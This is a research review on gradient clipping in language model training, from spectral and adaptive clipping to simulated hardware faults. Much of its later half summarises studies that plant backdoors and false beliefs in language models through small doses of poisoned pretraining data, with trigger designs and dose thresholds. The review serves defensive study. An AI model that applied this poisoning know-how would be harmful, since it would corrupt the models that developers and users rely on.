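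Global norm clipping rarely took effect in this comparison. The median gradient norm was 0.15, and the norm exceeded the threshold of 1 on only 10 of the 4,500 steps counted, so at least 28 of the 38 relative spikes went unclipped. The falling spectral threshold also had little to clip for the first 80% of the run, when it stayed above 1. This may be why it ended so close to global norm clipping.

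Clipping rules that produced fewer spikes did not reliably produce better models. Training with AGC produced 52 relative spikes and training with AdaGC produced 6, but their losses were almost equal. Per-tensor norm clipping with an adaptive threshold also did about as well as spectral clipping with a fixed threshold, so the comparison does not show that clipping singular values is better in itself.

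Further runs that changed parts of CAST suggest that the threshold matters most. Removing the row and column scaling raised the validation loss by only 0.001. Replacing the adaptive threshold with a fixed value of 0.1 raised the loss by 0.048, making it higher than with any of the nine other rules. But the rescaled gradient has much larger entries than the raw one, so 0.1 was a far stricter limit here than in the table.

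Part of CAST's lead over the plain spectral rules could also come from ordinary adaptive norm clipping. CAST clips the norms of the experts, which hold 95% of the parameters, and of the embeddings at 1.3 times a running average of clipped norms. The plain spectral rules left both unclipped. Spectral clipping applies to at most 2.4% of all parameters, although these make up about 70% of the non-embedding parameters active for a token. Li and colleagues did not test plain spectral clipping at 0.1 with adaptive norm clipping for the remaining parameters, which would settle the question.

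### Clipping the update or the raw gradient

The main results for SPECTRA, a method from Jiang and colleagues, come from clipping the optimizer's update. At 780 million parameters, SPECTRA lowered AdamW's validation loss from 2.608 to 2.582 after 16,000 steps. AdamW alone reached 2.590 with 20% more steps. Both the AdamW baseline and its SPECTRA version already clipped the raw gradient's global norm at 0.1, so this gain came on top of ordinary clipping. SPECTRA also lowered the loss of three other optimizers by 0.017 to 0.027.

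Clipping the update also changes training even when no batch is bad. With a limit of 10 on the singular values of each update and a weight decay of 0.1, the largest singular value of a square weight matrix cannot stay above 10/0.1 = 100 in the long run. Jiang and colleagues regard this as a form of regularization, a constraint that favours simpler models. The method also allows higher learning rates. Its gains are therefore weak evidence that it protects against bad samples, especially because a bad gradient still enters Adam's averages before the update is clipped.

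The researchers tested clipping raw gradients separately, in conditions meant to make it useful. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on SlimPajama, which they consider noisier than their usual data, with batches of only eight sequences. The optimizer was Signum, which averages recent gradients and then moves every parameter by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its average.

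| Method | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Signum, better of two learning rates | 3.688 |
| With the update clipped | 3.439 |
| With the raw gradient also clipped at 0.1 | 3.431 |
| With the raw gradient also clipped, threshold falling from 10 to 0.01 | 3.425 |

Clipping the update lowered the loss by 0.249, and also clipping the raw gradient lowered it by at most another 0.014. On cleaner data with batches of 32, adding raw-gradient clipping lowered the loss by 0.005. Jiang and colleagues conclude that clipping raw gradients helps more as noise increases, but the data and the batch size changed together, so their effects cannot be separated. They did not report results for clipping the raw gradient alone in this test. In the CAST comparison, spectral clipping of the raw gradient at 0.1, without update clipping, gave a loss 0.010 lower than global norm clipping.

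Yukhimchuk and colleagues replaced norm clipping of the raw gradient with spectral clipping. They trained GPT-2 with 124 million parameters from scratch on FineWeb, a large web-page dataset, using three optimizers: Adam, Muon and SGD with momentum, which steps along a running average of gradients without Adam's rescaling. They tried 50 settings of the learning rate and threshold for each combination of optimizer and clipping rule. Spectral clipping gave a lower training loss with all three optimizers. With SGD, the loss was 2.6% lower after 45 minutes of training, even though each step took longer. They give no such figure for Adam, the optimizer most relevant to pretraining.

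These runs used fixed thresholds rather than the layer-wise adaptive ones. The best spectral thresholds were very low, between 0.004 and 0.010, and probably affected ordinary batches as well as unusual ones. The best norm threshold with Adam was also low, at 0.046. As in the SPECTRA runs, some of the benefit may come from changing every step rather than limiting a few bad ones.

### Why Adam cancels constant clipping

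If clipping shortens every gradient by the same factor, the factor cancels when Adam divides its average gradient, m, by the square root of its average squared gradient, v. A norm threshold below the usual gradient length therefore hardly slows Adam, but it gives batches more equal weight when their gradients vary in length. Spectral clipping can affect Adam even if it acts at every step, because it shrinks strong directions relative to weak ones, and dividing by √v does not generally undo that.

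The effect of a rare spike does not cancel, and its size and duration depend on how quickly v decays. Kumar and colleagues multiplied the old v by 0.999 at each step, the usual default, while Li and colleagues used 0.95. The table assumes a parameter whose gradient is always 1 except for one spike of 100, and gives the size of the parameter's steps relative to the normal step.

| Steps after the spike | v keeps 0.999 of its old value | v keeps 0.95 of its old value |
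|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1.35 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 1.00 |

With β2 = 0.95, v rises so much that even the first step is shorter than normal, but the slowdown lasts only a few hundred steps, compared with over a thousand at 0.999. Clipping spikes is therefore more useful when v averages over more steps, which may partly explain why ZClip lowered the loss much more in its developers' runs than in the CAST comparison.

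SPAM, a variant of Adam by Huang and colleagues (2025), resets the optimizer's momentum so that old gradient spikes stop influencing later steps.

### Flipping bits during training

The most severe test of clipping under Adam comes from simulated hardware faults. Chips sometimes produce wrong results without reporting an error. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) simulated such faults in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* by flipping single bits in the inputs of matrix multiplications while training LLaMA-style models on web text. They used AdamW, batches of 512 sequences and a global clipping threshold of 1.

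Only bit flips in a number's exponent, which sets its order of magnitude, did noticeable damage. Such a flip can multiply the number by 65,536 or far more, depending on the bit. Faults during the forward pass, when the model makes its predictions, rarely raised the final loss. Faults during backpropagation corrupted the gradient, whose norm, normally about 2, rose to between 100 and 10¹⁹ in some runs and became infinite in others.

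Without clipping, one such gradient stopped training altogether. The square of a gradient above about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ is too large for the number format, so the computer stores v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, as infinity. Each later v is 0.999 times the previous one plus a new term, so it stays infinite. Adam divides m, its running average of gradients, by √v and gets zero, so the affected parameters never move again. With clipping, the same fault at the same rate produced repeated bumps in the loss, but training continued.

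An infinite norm instead made the clipped gradient zero everywhere, because norm clipping multiplies the gradient by the threshold divided by its norm, and dividing by infinity gives zero. The program in effect skipped the batch, but Adam still took a step about 90% as long as the previous one, because m, its running average of gradients, had lost only a tenth of its value. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that in a run spread over thousands of processors, one faulty processor could in this way wipe out the work of all the others for that step. For a single bad batch, though, losing the whole gradient may be better than keeping a corrupted one at the full length the threshold allows.

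The damage that remained with clipping depended on how often faults occurred. The table gives the loss of a 60-million-parameter model after 1,000 steps, averaged over ten random seeds.

| Steps with a fault | Evaluation loss |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| One in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| One in 100 | 4.33 |
| One in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

A single one-step fault had no measurable effect on the final loss, while a nine-step fault raised it by 0.05. In longer runs of 10,000 steps, faults began about once every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps. They raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61 in the model with 60 million parameters, from 3.25 to 3.37 in the one with 350 million and from 3.26 to 3.34 in the one with 1.3 billion. These increases set the models back by 3,000 to 4,000 steps, or 30 to 40 steps per fault.

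Clipping leaves so much damage partly because a global threshold does not control how the gradient is spread across parameters. If a gradient of length 1 is spread evenly over 60 million parameters, each entry is about 0.00013. If a fault concentrates the same length in 1,000 parameters, each entry there is about 0.03, or 245 times as large. Global clipping scales the two gradients by the same factor, but for Adam the second is a large spike in those 1,000 parameters. Consistent with this, Altenbernd and colleagues saw the largest average step in any group of parameters jump immediately after a fault, before the loss began to rise.

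They used such jumps, together with jumps in the gradient norm, to detect faults. When the detector flagged a step, the program discarded and recomputed it. The final losses then matched those of the fault-free runs at all three model sizes, and computing time rose by about 1%. Clipping the same gradients had kept the runs going but had not restored their quality.

Repeating a step would not help against a bad document, because the same text would produce the same gradient. The closest equivalent would be to skip the batch. The faults were far more extreme than anything text is likely to cause. An improbable token produces an error of bounded length at the output layer, whereas a flipped bit can multiply a number by billions anywhere in the network. Training survived these faults, which is good evidence that clipping prevents numerical collapse, but the lasting loss of quality shows that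 preventing collapse is not enough to preserve quality.

### Artificial spikes and wrong labels

Yukhimchuk and colleagues tested their adaptive thresholds on gradients with artificial spikes. They trained a small network to compute the product of three of its 100 inputs. Each step had a 10% chance of adding a rank-one error to the gradient, with a size drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. The smallest errors had size 2, and about one in 74 exceeded 100. SGD with momentum did better with spectral clipping than with norm clipping, and it also beat Adam. The quantile threshold gave the best result, while the running average only matched carefully tuned fixed thresholds.

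The threshold example suggests a reason. Errors from this distribution have an average size of 22, so errors in a tenth of the steps add about 2 to the running average, more than twice the best fixed spectral threshold of 0.89. A tenth of the steps is too few to move the quantile much. In the earlier test by Jiang and colleagues, where every gradient contained a spike, a quantile of the raw singular values would have risen with the spikes too. Their fixed threshold worked because they knew how large the clean gradient could be. The artificial errors in both tests pointed in random directions and averaged to zero, which favours clipping.

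Wrong labels are closer to poisoned text, because they come from the data and can push the model consistently in one direction. Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh (2026), in *Understanding Clipping in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, studied them in fine-tuning without backpropagation. Zeroth-order training estimates gradients by measuring the loss at two nearby points. The program picks a random direction u and moves the weights w slightly forwards and backwards along it. For example i in the batch, the slope of the loss fᵢ is

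sᵢ = (fᵢ(w + λu) − fᵢ(w − λu)) / 2λ,

where λ is a small distance. The program averages the slopes over the batch and moves the weights along u accordingly. Since each example contributes only one number, the program can clip examples separately at almost no cost, avoiding the main obstacle to per-example clipping in ordinary training.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With 30% of the training labels wrong, clipping each gradient at 50 raised test accuracy from 68.1% to 73.7%. The advantage generally grew as the share of wrong labels rose to 30% and beyond, but it had disappeared by 50%. Mislabelled examples had larger gradients than correct ones, so they were clipped more often. With more wrong labels, the model could no longer learn which answer was normal, and the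 two groups' gradients became similar.

On average over the random directions, clipping at 50 reduces the contribution of an example with a gradient of length 600 to about 40, and one of length 100 to about 38. An example that the model fits badly therefore has only slightly more influence than one it fits moderately well. Some of the most frequently clipped examples in the original data had wrong labels, but others were ambiguous. Clipping also made the model overconfident, with an average gap between its confidence and its accuracy of 11 to 14 percentage points, compared with 2 points without clipping.

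Clipping the batch average helped less than per-example clipping, even on the original labels. Over five runs, accuracy was at most 81.1% with the average clipped, compared with 80.9% without clipping and up to 83.0% with per-example clipping. The advantage of per-example clipping also seems to depend on the zeroth-order method. Gollapudi and colleagues trained on the original labels with backpropagation, once per setting, and got 88.2% with per-example clipping, 88.6% with the average clipped and 87.8% without clipping.

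## Experiments with poisoned training data

In the direct tests of clipping against planted behaviour, researchers trained small models and clipped each example's gradient before averaging. This stopped some attacks almost completely, made others harder and had no useful effect on a few. Researchers have also measured how much poisoned data it takes to plant a behaviour during pretraining, but they did not vary the clipping in those experiments.

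### Clipping each example in small classifiers

Hong and colleagues first checked whether poisoned samples produce gradients that clipping would shrink. They trained classifiers on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images, and compared the average gradients of poisoned and clean samples. In one attack, they overlaid coats on pictures of dresses and kept the label "dress". The gradients of these samples were longer than clean ones and pointed partly in the opposite direction. In the other, a simple backdoor, they put a white square in the corner of 1% of the images and labelled them all as coats. These gradients were also much longer at first, but the difference shrank as the model learned the backdoor. Clipping can therefore weaken such a backdoor mainly while the model is still learning it.

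They then tried per-example clipping without the noise that private training normally adds. In the first test, the attacker adds one altered but correctly labelled sample so that the model misclassifies one chosen target after retraining. For a logistic regression model trained on purchase records, a clipping threshold of 0.1 cut the attack's success rate from 46.58% to 9.33%, and the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. For a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a threshold of 1 cut the success rate to 1.33%, and the model lost 4% of its accuracy. For a convolutional network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, a threshold of 0.1 cut the success rate from 50% to 21%, but the model lost almost half its accuracy.

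Adding noise to clipping gave little extra protection against a single poisoned sample. With the best combination of the two, the attack's success rate was 8.97% on the purchase records and 21.21% on CIFAR-10, about the same as with clipping alone. On CIFAR-10, however, the combination reduced accuracy by only 15%.

An attacker with several poisoned samples could get around clipping. On the purchase records, the success rate stayed above 94% at every threshold. Lowering the threshold from 8 to 0.1 raised the average number of poisoned samples the attacker needed from 1.08 to 5.43. This fits the bound of kC/B on the contribution of k poisoned samples, since an attacker can make up for a lower C with a higher k. Thresholds below 0.1 did not raise the number further, probably because they shorten the clean gradients too, so the poisoned samples keep the same relative weight.

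Adding enough noise lowered this attack's success rate to 7.14%, but the logistic regression model lost about 75% of its accuracy.

Hong and colleagues also tested attacks meant to lower overall accuracy. In one, they added mislabelled images equal to 40% of the clean training set. The model lost 2.8% of its accuracy without clipping and 1.1% with a threshold of 4. Under a stronger attack from earlier work, it lost 17.8% without clipping and 21.7% with a threshold of 2. Neither higher thresholds nor noise helped. Of the 4,320 poisoned samples in this attack, 3,970 were copies of a single image. The copies all push the model the same way, so their effects add up even if clipping limits each one. Hong and colleagues consider such poison unrealistic.

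In another experiment, clipping and a little noise were used in only one of the two training stages. The single-sample attack succeeded 17.81% of the time when they were used only in retraining, where the poison was, and 16.67% of the time when they were used only in the earlier, clean stage. A model can thus carry some resistance over into later, unprotected training. The resistance was limited, however, because an attacker with several samples still succeeded every time against the model protected only in the clean stage, needing 3.47 samples on average, compared with 1.79 without any protection.

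### Backdoors in text classifiers

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, tested the same defence on text. They poisoned 100 film reviews from IMDb, 500 encyclopedia entries from DBpedia and 25 short questions from the TREC data set, less than half a per cent of each training set. They put the backdoor's trigger, the phrase "differential privacy", at the start of each poisoned example and gave the example a wrong label.

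The table shows the effect of clipping without noise on BERT, a language model with 109 million parameters. The attack figure is the percentage of test examples that the model put in the attacker's chosen class when the trigger was present, minus the percentage it put there without the trigger, so it can fall slightly below zero.

| Clipping threshold | IMDb accuracy | IMDb attack | DBpedia accuracy | DBpedia attack | TREC accuracy | TREC attack |
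|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.2 | 90.7 | 95.6 | 75.1 | 95.8 | 100.0 |
| 10⁻³ | 88.1 | 88.0 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 87.4 | 50.1 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 96.4 | 100.0 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 84.8 | −0.9 | 99.2 | −0.2 | 95.4 | 100.0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 80.8 | 2.9 | 99.0 | −0.1 | 92.8 | 95.0 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 50.3 | −1.4 | 98.8 | −0.2 | 62.0 | 16.0 |

Clipping at a threshold of 10⁻⁵ removed the backdoor from both the DBpedia and IMDb models. It did not reduce accuracy on DBpedia but reduced it by about three points on IMDb. On TREC, the backdoor remained until clipping had made the model nearly useless. Xu and colleagues suggest that the trigger was harder to suppress there because the questions average only 11 words, so the trigger makes up much more of the text.

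The thresholds that worked were so low that they probably shortened almost every gradient, clean or poisoned. In ordinary training, examples that the model already predicts well have short gradients, so surprising examples, including poisoned ones, dominate the updates. Clipping almost every gradient gives all examples nearly equal weight, which reduces the poison's influence to roughly its share of the data. If this explanation is right, these results are weak evidence of how well a threshold that clips only unusually long gradients would work.

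Noise alone gave a similar pattern. It removed the backdoor on IMDb and DBpedia with little or no loss of accuracy, but on TREC it did so only when accuracy had fallen to 40.4%. On TREC, clipping alone at 10⁻⁶ left an attack success rate of 95%, and a noise multiplier of 0.1 alone left 80.2%. Combining them reduced the rate to 30.8%, with an accuracy of 87.4%. In this case, results for private training as a whole would greatly overstate the effect of clipping alone.

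The right threshold also depended on the attack. At a threshold of 10⁻⁵, the fixed phrase succeeded only 0.2% of the time against a convolutional network trained on DBpedia, but a trigger that Xu and colleagues had optimized against the model succeeded 98.6% of the time. A defender who set the threshold by testing only the fixed phrase would have remained vulnerable to the optimized trigger. Clipping at 10⁻⁶ also increased the average length of training from 8.9 passes over the data to 28.7.

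Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) found in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* that poisoned data designed to account for gradient clipping keeps more of its effect under clipping than ordinary poisoned data does.

### The cost of private pretraining

Google has shown that per-example clipping is possible throughout the pretraining of a language model. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe training a 1-billion-parameter model with clipping and noise to protect the privacy of its training data. Training took 100,000 updates, and each batch held about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 530 million tokens. Such large batches keep the noise small relative to the sum of the gradients. The 2,048 chips each processed 64 groups of four sequences before each update.

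The model performed far worse than Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size that Google trained without these protections. Its results were closer to those of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
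| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

These gaps reflect more than clipping, because VaultGemma also had noise added to every update, and used shorter sequences and an older training recipe than Gemma 3. A model trained with the same clipping but no noise would show how much clipping contributes, but Sinha and colleagues don't report one, since clipping alone gives no formal privacy guarantee.

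They tested the model for memorized training text and found none. They did not test it against poison, but their privacy guarantee implies some protection. Adding one sequence to the training data can multiply the probability of any outcome, including a working backdoor, by at most e², or about 7.4, apart from a negligible extra term. For k sequences the factor is e^(2k), by a standard rule that Jagielski and colleagues also use. If a backdoor had a 0.1% chance of appearing without poison, its chance would be at most 0.7% with one poisoned sequence, 5.5% with two and 40% with three. With four, the bound exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer limits the backdoor's probability.

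The 250 documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues would fill about 410 of VaultGemma's sequences, far beyond the range of the guarantee. A rough calculation suggests that the noise might not mask their effect either. In any fixed direction, the noise in one update is typically 0.61 times the clipping threshold C, before division by the batch size. Over 100,000 updates, this random noise adds up to about 0.61 × √100,000 × C, or 194C. The run covered about 53 trillion tokens from a data set of 13 trillion, so each sequence came up about four times. If all 410 poisoned sequences pushed the model in the same direction every time, as hard as clipping allows, their contributions would total about 1,700C, more than eight times the noise. Real poison would have a smaller effect, because its gradients are never perfectly aligned and shrink as the model learns it. The model might still resist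 such an attack in practice, but only an experiment could show whether it does.

### A few hundred documents in a pretraining run

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models to find out how many poisoned documents it takes to create a backdoor. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they trained models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents placed randomly in the data, using three random seeds for each setup.

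The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. With 250, the rise was more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model but only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, where the attack succeeded despite more than twenty times as much clean text.

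Poison this sparse barely changes the gradient norm that clipping acts on. If the 13-billion-parameter model trained on batches of 2 million tokens, its run would have about 130,000 updates. At most 250 of them would contain poison, usually a single document that made up less than 0.1% of its batch. With sequences of 2,048 tokens, a poisoned sequence would need a gradient norm of almost 1,000 to reach a global threshold of 1 by itself. The random tokens in these documents are extremely improbable, but the error from each token at the output layer is still bounded.

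Adam may also make poison less sensitive to dilution and clipping. Some parameters, such as those belonging to a very rare token, may receive a gradient only when the trigger appears. If such a parameter's gradient has been zero for a long time and then takes the value g, Adam's averages with the default settings become m = 0.1g and v = 0.001g². The step is the learning rate times m/√v, which is about 3.2 times the learning rate whatever the size of g. Making the batch ten times as large, or clipping the gradient to a tenth of its size, would therefore not change the step. Most parameters also receive gradients from clean text, so this can explain only part of the effect, and Souly and colleagues did not test this explanation.

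In an earlier study, *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and then fine-tuned them as chatbots. Their gibberish backdoor clearly survived the fine-tuning when poison made up 0.001% of the data (1 million tokens), but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens). In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the attack failed with about 170,000 poisoned tokens and succeeded with 420,000. The minimum amount of poison needed was of the same order of magnitude in both studies, even though Zhang and colleagues used different documents and measured success only after fine-tuning.

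Most of their other experiments poisoned a much larger share of the data, 0.1%. Three of the four attacks had a measurable effect after fine-tuning. One was the gibberish backdoor, and another made the model repeat its prompt after a trigger. The third needed no trigger and made the model favour certain products, such as one printer brand over another, or false facts. The fourth, meant to make the model answer harmful requests, failed because the models never learned to give coherent harmful answers, even before safety training.

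The attack on the model's beliefs is probably the hardest for clipping to stop. Its documents are short, fluent conversations in ordinary English, in which only the preference or the fact is false. Such text is unlikely to produce a higher loss than an honest product comparison. Zhang and colleagues expect these documents to pass filters for the same reason.

### Why dense batches needed more poison

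Souly and colleagues also tested whether the distribution of poison among batches matters. They took a 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints, and resumed training about halfway through its original run. The new backdoor made the model switch from English to German after a trigger. They inserted a poisoned batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step, and poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the 1,024 sequences in each of those batches.

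At a given density, the attack needed about the same number of poisoned sequences whether poisoned batches came at every step or every fifth step. With denser batches, it needed more poisoned sequences in total. Souly and colleagues hypothesize that the model must take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour, and that denser batches deliver the same number of poisoned sequences in fewer steps. They expect real attacks to have too few poisoned samples per batch for this effect to matter.

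A cap on the size of each step would produce the same pattern. Suppose every poisoned sequence has a gradient of length 20 in the same direction, and the clean sequences add little to the batch gradient. At a density of 10%, the poison contributes a length of 2 to the batch gradient, and at 50% it contributes 10. Norm clipping at 1 would cut both to about 1, so the denser batch would use five times as much poison to move the model the same distance. This explanation is untested, and Adam could have a similar effect without clipping, because it also limits how far a large gradient can move a parameter. Repeating the experiment without clipping would show whether the effect of density weakens.

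Even if a cap explains the pattern, it did not stop the attack. In another test, Souly and colleagues trained three Pythia checkpoints on batches of only poisoned samples, with the learning rate fixed at the lowest value in the original schedule. The backdoor worked well at all three checkpoints after four such batches.

Their fine-tuning experiments show more directly how step size affects the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 examples, one at a time, with different learning rates. When they cut the learning rate to a sixteenth, the attack needed 90 poisoned examples instead of 20 to succeed more than 80% of the time. Clipping would differ from a lower learning rate in that it mainly shortens the steps with the largest gradients, rather than slowing all learning equally.

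The Pythia backdoors did not visibly harm performance on standard benchmarks. Souly and colleagues gave one model five fully poisoned batches near the end of its training, followed by 995 clean ones, and compared it with the original. The two models' scores differed by at most one percentage point, and on HellaSwag they were 49.7% and 49.6%. Further clean training slowly weakened the backdoors.

### Poison chosen for the direction of its gradient

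In the experiments so far, the poisoned text contained the behaviour the attacker wanted. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, instead taught language models a secret response to a secret prompt without including the pair in the training data. They chose texts whose gradients pointed, as nearly as possible, in the same direction as the pair's gradient. They wanted to let the owner of a data set prove that someone had trained a model on it.

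The experiments used models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, trained from scratch on data in which poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. An unpoisoned model would have had about a 1 in 10⁵⁵ chance of matching the secret responses as well as the largest poisoned model did. Benchmark scores hardly changed. On HellaSwag, the unpoisoned 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 36.5%, and the poisoned ones between 36.1% and 36.4%.

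In one experiment with the 360-million-parameter model, about 290 poisoned sequences of 512 tokens were again enough for the poisoning to work. They made up 0.003% of the 5 billion training tokens and appeared on average once every 33 batches in a run of some 9,500 updates.

This method depends on the direction of the gradient, which norm clipping leaves unchanged. Filtering the text would have worked much better, because the poisoned texts read like strings of unrelated words and a quality classifier rated every one of them as low quality.

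### Poison and the general quality of a model

A backdoor attacker wants the rest of the model to work normally. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied the opposite case, in which poison makes the whole model worse. They pretrained pairs of models in the same way, one on clean data and one on data with random poison, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly

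Δ = Cεᵃ,

where ε is the share of poisoned data. C and a are fitted constants (this C is not a clipping threshold), and both changed with the size of the model and during training.

The exponent a was not a whole number, which simple theory cannot explain. If the loss changes smoothly as poison is added, the damage near the best clean model should grow with the square of ε. Halder and colleagues show that a trade-off very similar to the one in per-example clipping can produce other exponents. Suppose that training truncates unusual examples at a level τ. A low τ discards information from rare clean examples and causes an error proportional to τ^(−β). A high τ lets in more of the poison, which causes an error proportional to ετ^γ. The two errors are in balance when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and the damage is then proportional to

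ε^(2β/(β+γ)).

In one version of their model, β is 2 and γ is 1, so the exponent is 4/3. Cutting the poison to a tenth then reduces the damage by a factor of about 22, whereas the smooth theory predicts a factor of 100, so small amounts of poison do more harm than the smooth theory suggests. The best truncation level falls by about half for every tenfold increase in poison, so a developer who does not know how much of the data is bad cannot calculate it in advance.

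The calculation applies to linear regression, where the truncation acts on each example separately. Halder and colleagues suggest that limited training time has a similar effect to truncation in language models. Their fitted curves are therefore not evidence about gradient clipping.

### Whether the poisoned runs used clipping

If the pretraining runs used norm clipping, then the attacks succeeded despite it. None of the three studies of planted behaviour states a threshold, but all three took the settings for at least some of their runs from existing models:

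| Runs | Source of the training settings | Stated clipping threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 72 models | Not specified | None |
| Souly and colleagues, Pythia tests | Configuration of the original Pythia checkpoints | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Official settings of OLMo, an open model family | None |
| Bouaziz and colleagues | Meta's Lingua training code and the recipe of SmolLM, another open model family | None |

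The Pythia tests and the runs by Zhang and colleagues would have inherited any clipping in the original settings. Zhang and colleagues say they changed only the number of training steps and adjusted the learning-rate schedule to match. Bouaziz and colleagues refer to separate configuration files for their training details. Global norm clipping is standard in pretraining, so most of these attacks probably succeeded with clipping on, but the papers do not confirm it.

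Even a confirmed threshold would show only that clipping had not stopped the attacks, not whether they would have needed less poison without it. Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment that compares pretraining a language model on the same poisoned data with and without clipping.

Souly and colleagues found that their backdoor needed between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, even in models with 600 million parameters, which are fairly cheap to train. Researchers could therefore test clipping by training such models on several doses in this range, with and without clipping, and checking whether the minimum dose changes. They would need several random seeds, because small differences in the dose could be due to chance. They would also need to record how often clipping acted on the poisoned batches. If it rarely did, any change in the minimum dose would have to come from clipping's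 effect on the clean batches.

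## What the logs of large pretraining runs show

Web text contains some accidental junk even after filtering, so the logs of ordinary pretraining runs offer evidence of how well clipping limits the harm. The most detailed recent figures come from Open-1B, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that the company Gensyn trained on 400 billion tokens. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that the run clipped the global gradient norm at 1. Batches held 768 sequences of 4,096 tokens at first, 1,152 for most of the run and 2,304 for the last tenth.

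### How often clipping acts

The gradient norm exceeded the threshold on 343 of Open-1B's 80,957 steps, or 0.42%. Most of these were in the first 1,300 steps. After that, clipping acted on about 130 steps, or 0.16%, and never on two in a row. On about three quarters of these later steps, the norm was below 2, so clipping removed less than half of the gradient's length.

Clipping was rare because the threshold was far above the usual norm. After the first 1,300 steps the median norm was 0.128, and a gradient could be seven times that size without being clipped. One step in a hundred had a norm above 0.383, three times the median, and clipping left about five out of six of those steps unchanged.

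Other runs with the same threshold had very different clipping rates. In Li and colleagues' comparison of ten clipping rules, which used batches of 2,048 longer sequences, global norm clipping at 1 acted on 0.2% of steps. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) reports rates of 35.1% and 38.3% for models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. In these models, each layer receives a weighted mixture of the outputs of earlier layers. Computing the weights from only a small part of each output cut the rates to 11.0% and 9.9%.

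*RMNP* (2026) reports the highest clipping rate. When a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained with AdamW, clipping acted at every step. With two other optimizers, the rate fell as training went on.

A high clipping rate is poor evidence of bad data. In the smaller attention-residual model, the gradient norm averaged 0.975 with a standard deviation of about 0.42, so a threshold of 1 clipped ordinary batches. The architecture and the optimizer also changed the clipping rate severalfold.

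Comparing each gradient norm with recent ones is a better way to find unusual batches. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) does this for 32 training runs of tiny bilingual models, with a clipping threshold of 1 and batches of only 8,192 predicted tokens. In 4,089 of about 11.6 million updates, or about one in 2,800, the norm was more than five times the median of the previous 100 steps. The largest norm was 385. The small batches may have contributed to such high values.

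### What the triggering batches contained

Open-1B's second safeguard skipped five optimizer steps whenever the gradient norm before clipping exceeded 5. Two batches triggered it, with norms of 5.78 at step 1,782 and 6.88 at step 43,737. A norm of 7.06 at step 247 did not, presumably because the rule was not yet active. Donaghy and colleagues write that the isolated clipping events are consistent with batches that contain few distinct tokens or some other anomaly. They infer this from the pattern of the norms and do not report reading the batches.

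A single bad sequence probably did not cause the larger spike, because in a batch of 1,152 its gradient would need a norm of about 7,900 to raise the average to 6.88. A single bad document is more plausible, because it could fill many sequences in the same batch. The program joined documents into one long stream, cut the stream into sequences, and put neighbouring sequences in the same batch. The data included code files of up to a megabyte. At four bytes per token, a one-megabyte file would fill about 60 sequences, and if their gradients all pointed the same way, each would need a norm of only about 130.

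Anyone with suitable hardware could check this by rebuilding the batch from step 43,737 and computing a separate gradient for each of its sequences. Gensyn released the full data set, a checkpoint for every hundred steps, and software that reproduces any step bit for bit.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025), the report on the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 family of open models, examines training batches to explain frequent spikes in an earlier OLMo model. Large spikes in the gradient norm often came shortly before spikes in the loss, and larger models had more of them. Many of the batches at which spikes occurred contained long runs of repeated n-grams (short spans of tokens).

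To prevent gradient spikes, the developers of OLMo 2 removed every document in which a span of 1 to 13 tokens was repeated 32 or more times. The training program also detected any remaining repetitions and left them out of the loss. In a comparison of two runs, this masking prevented many spikes but not all, and it did not stop the slow rise in the gradient norm over an earlier model's run. The developers used filtering and masking in addition to clipping, with a threshold of 1 and batches of 1,024 or 2,048 sequences of 4,096 tokens.

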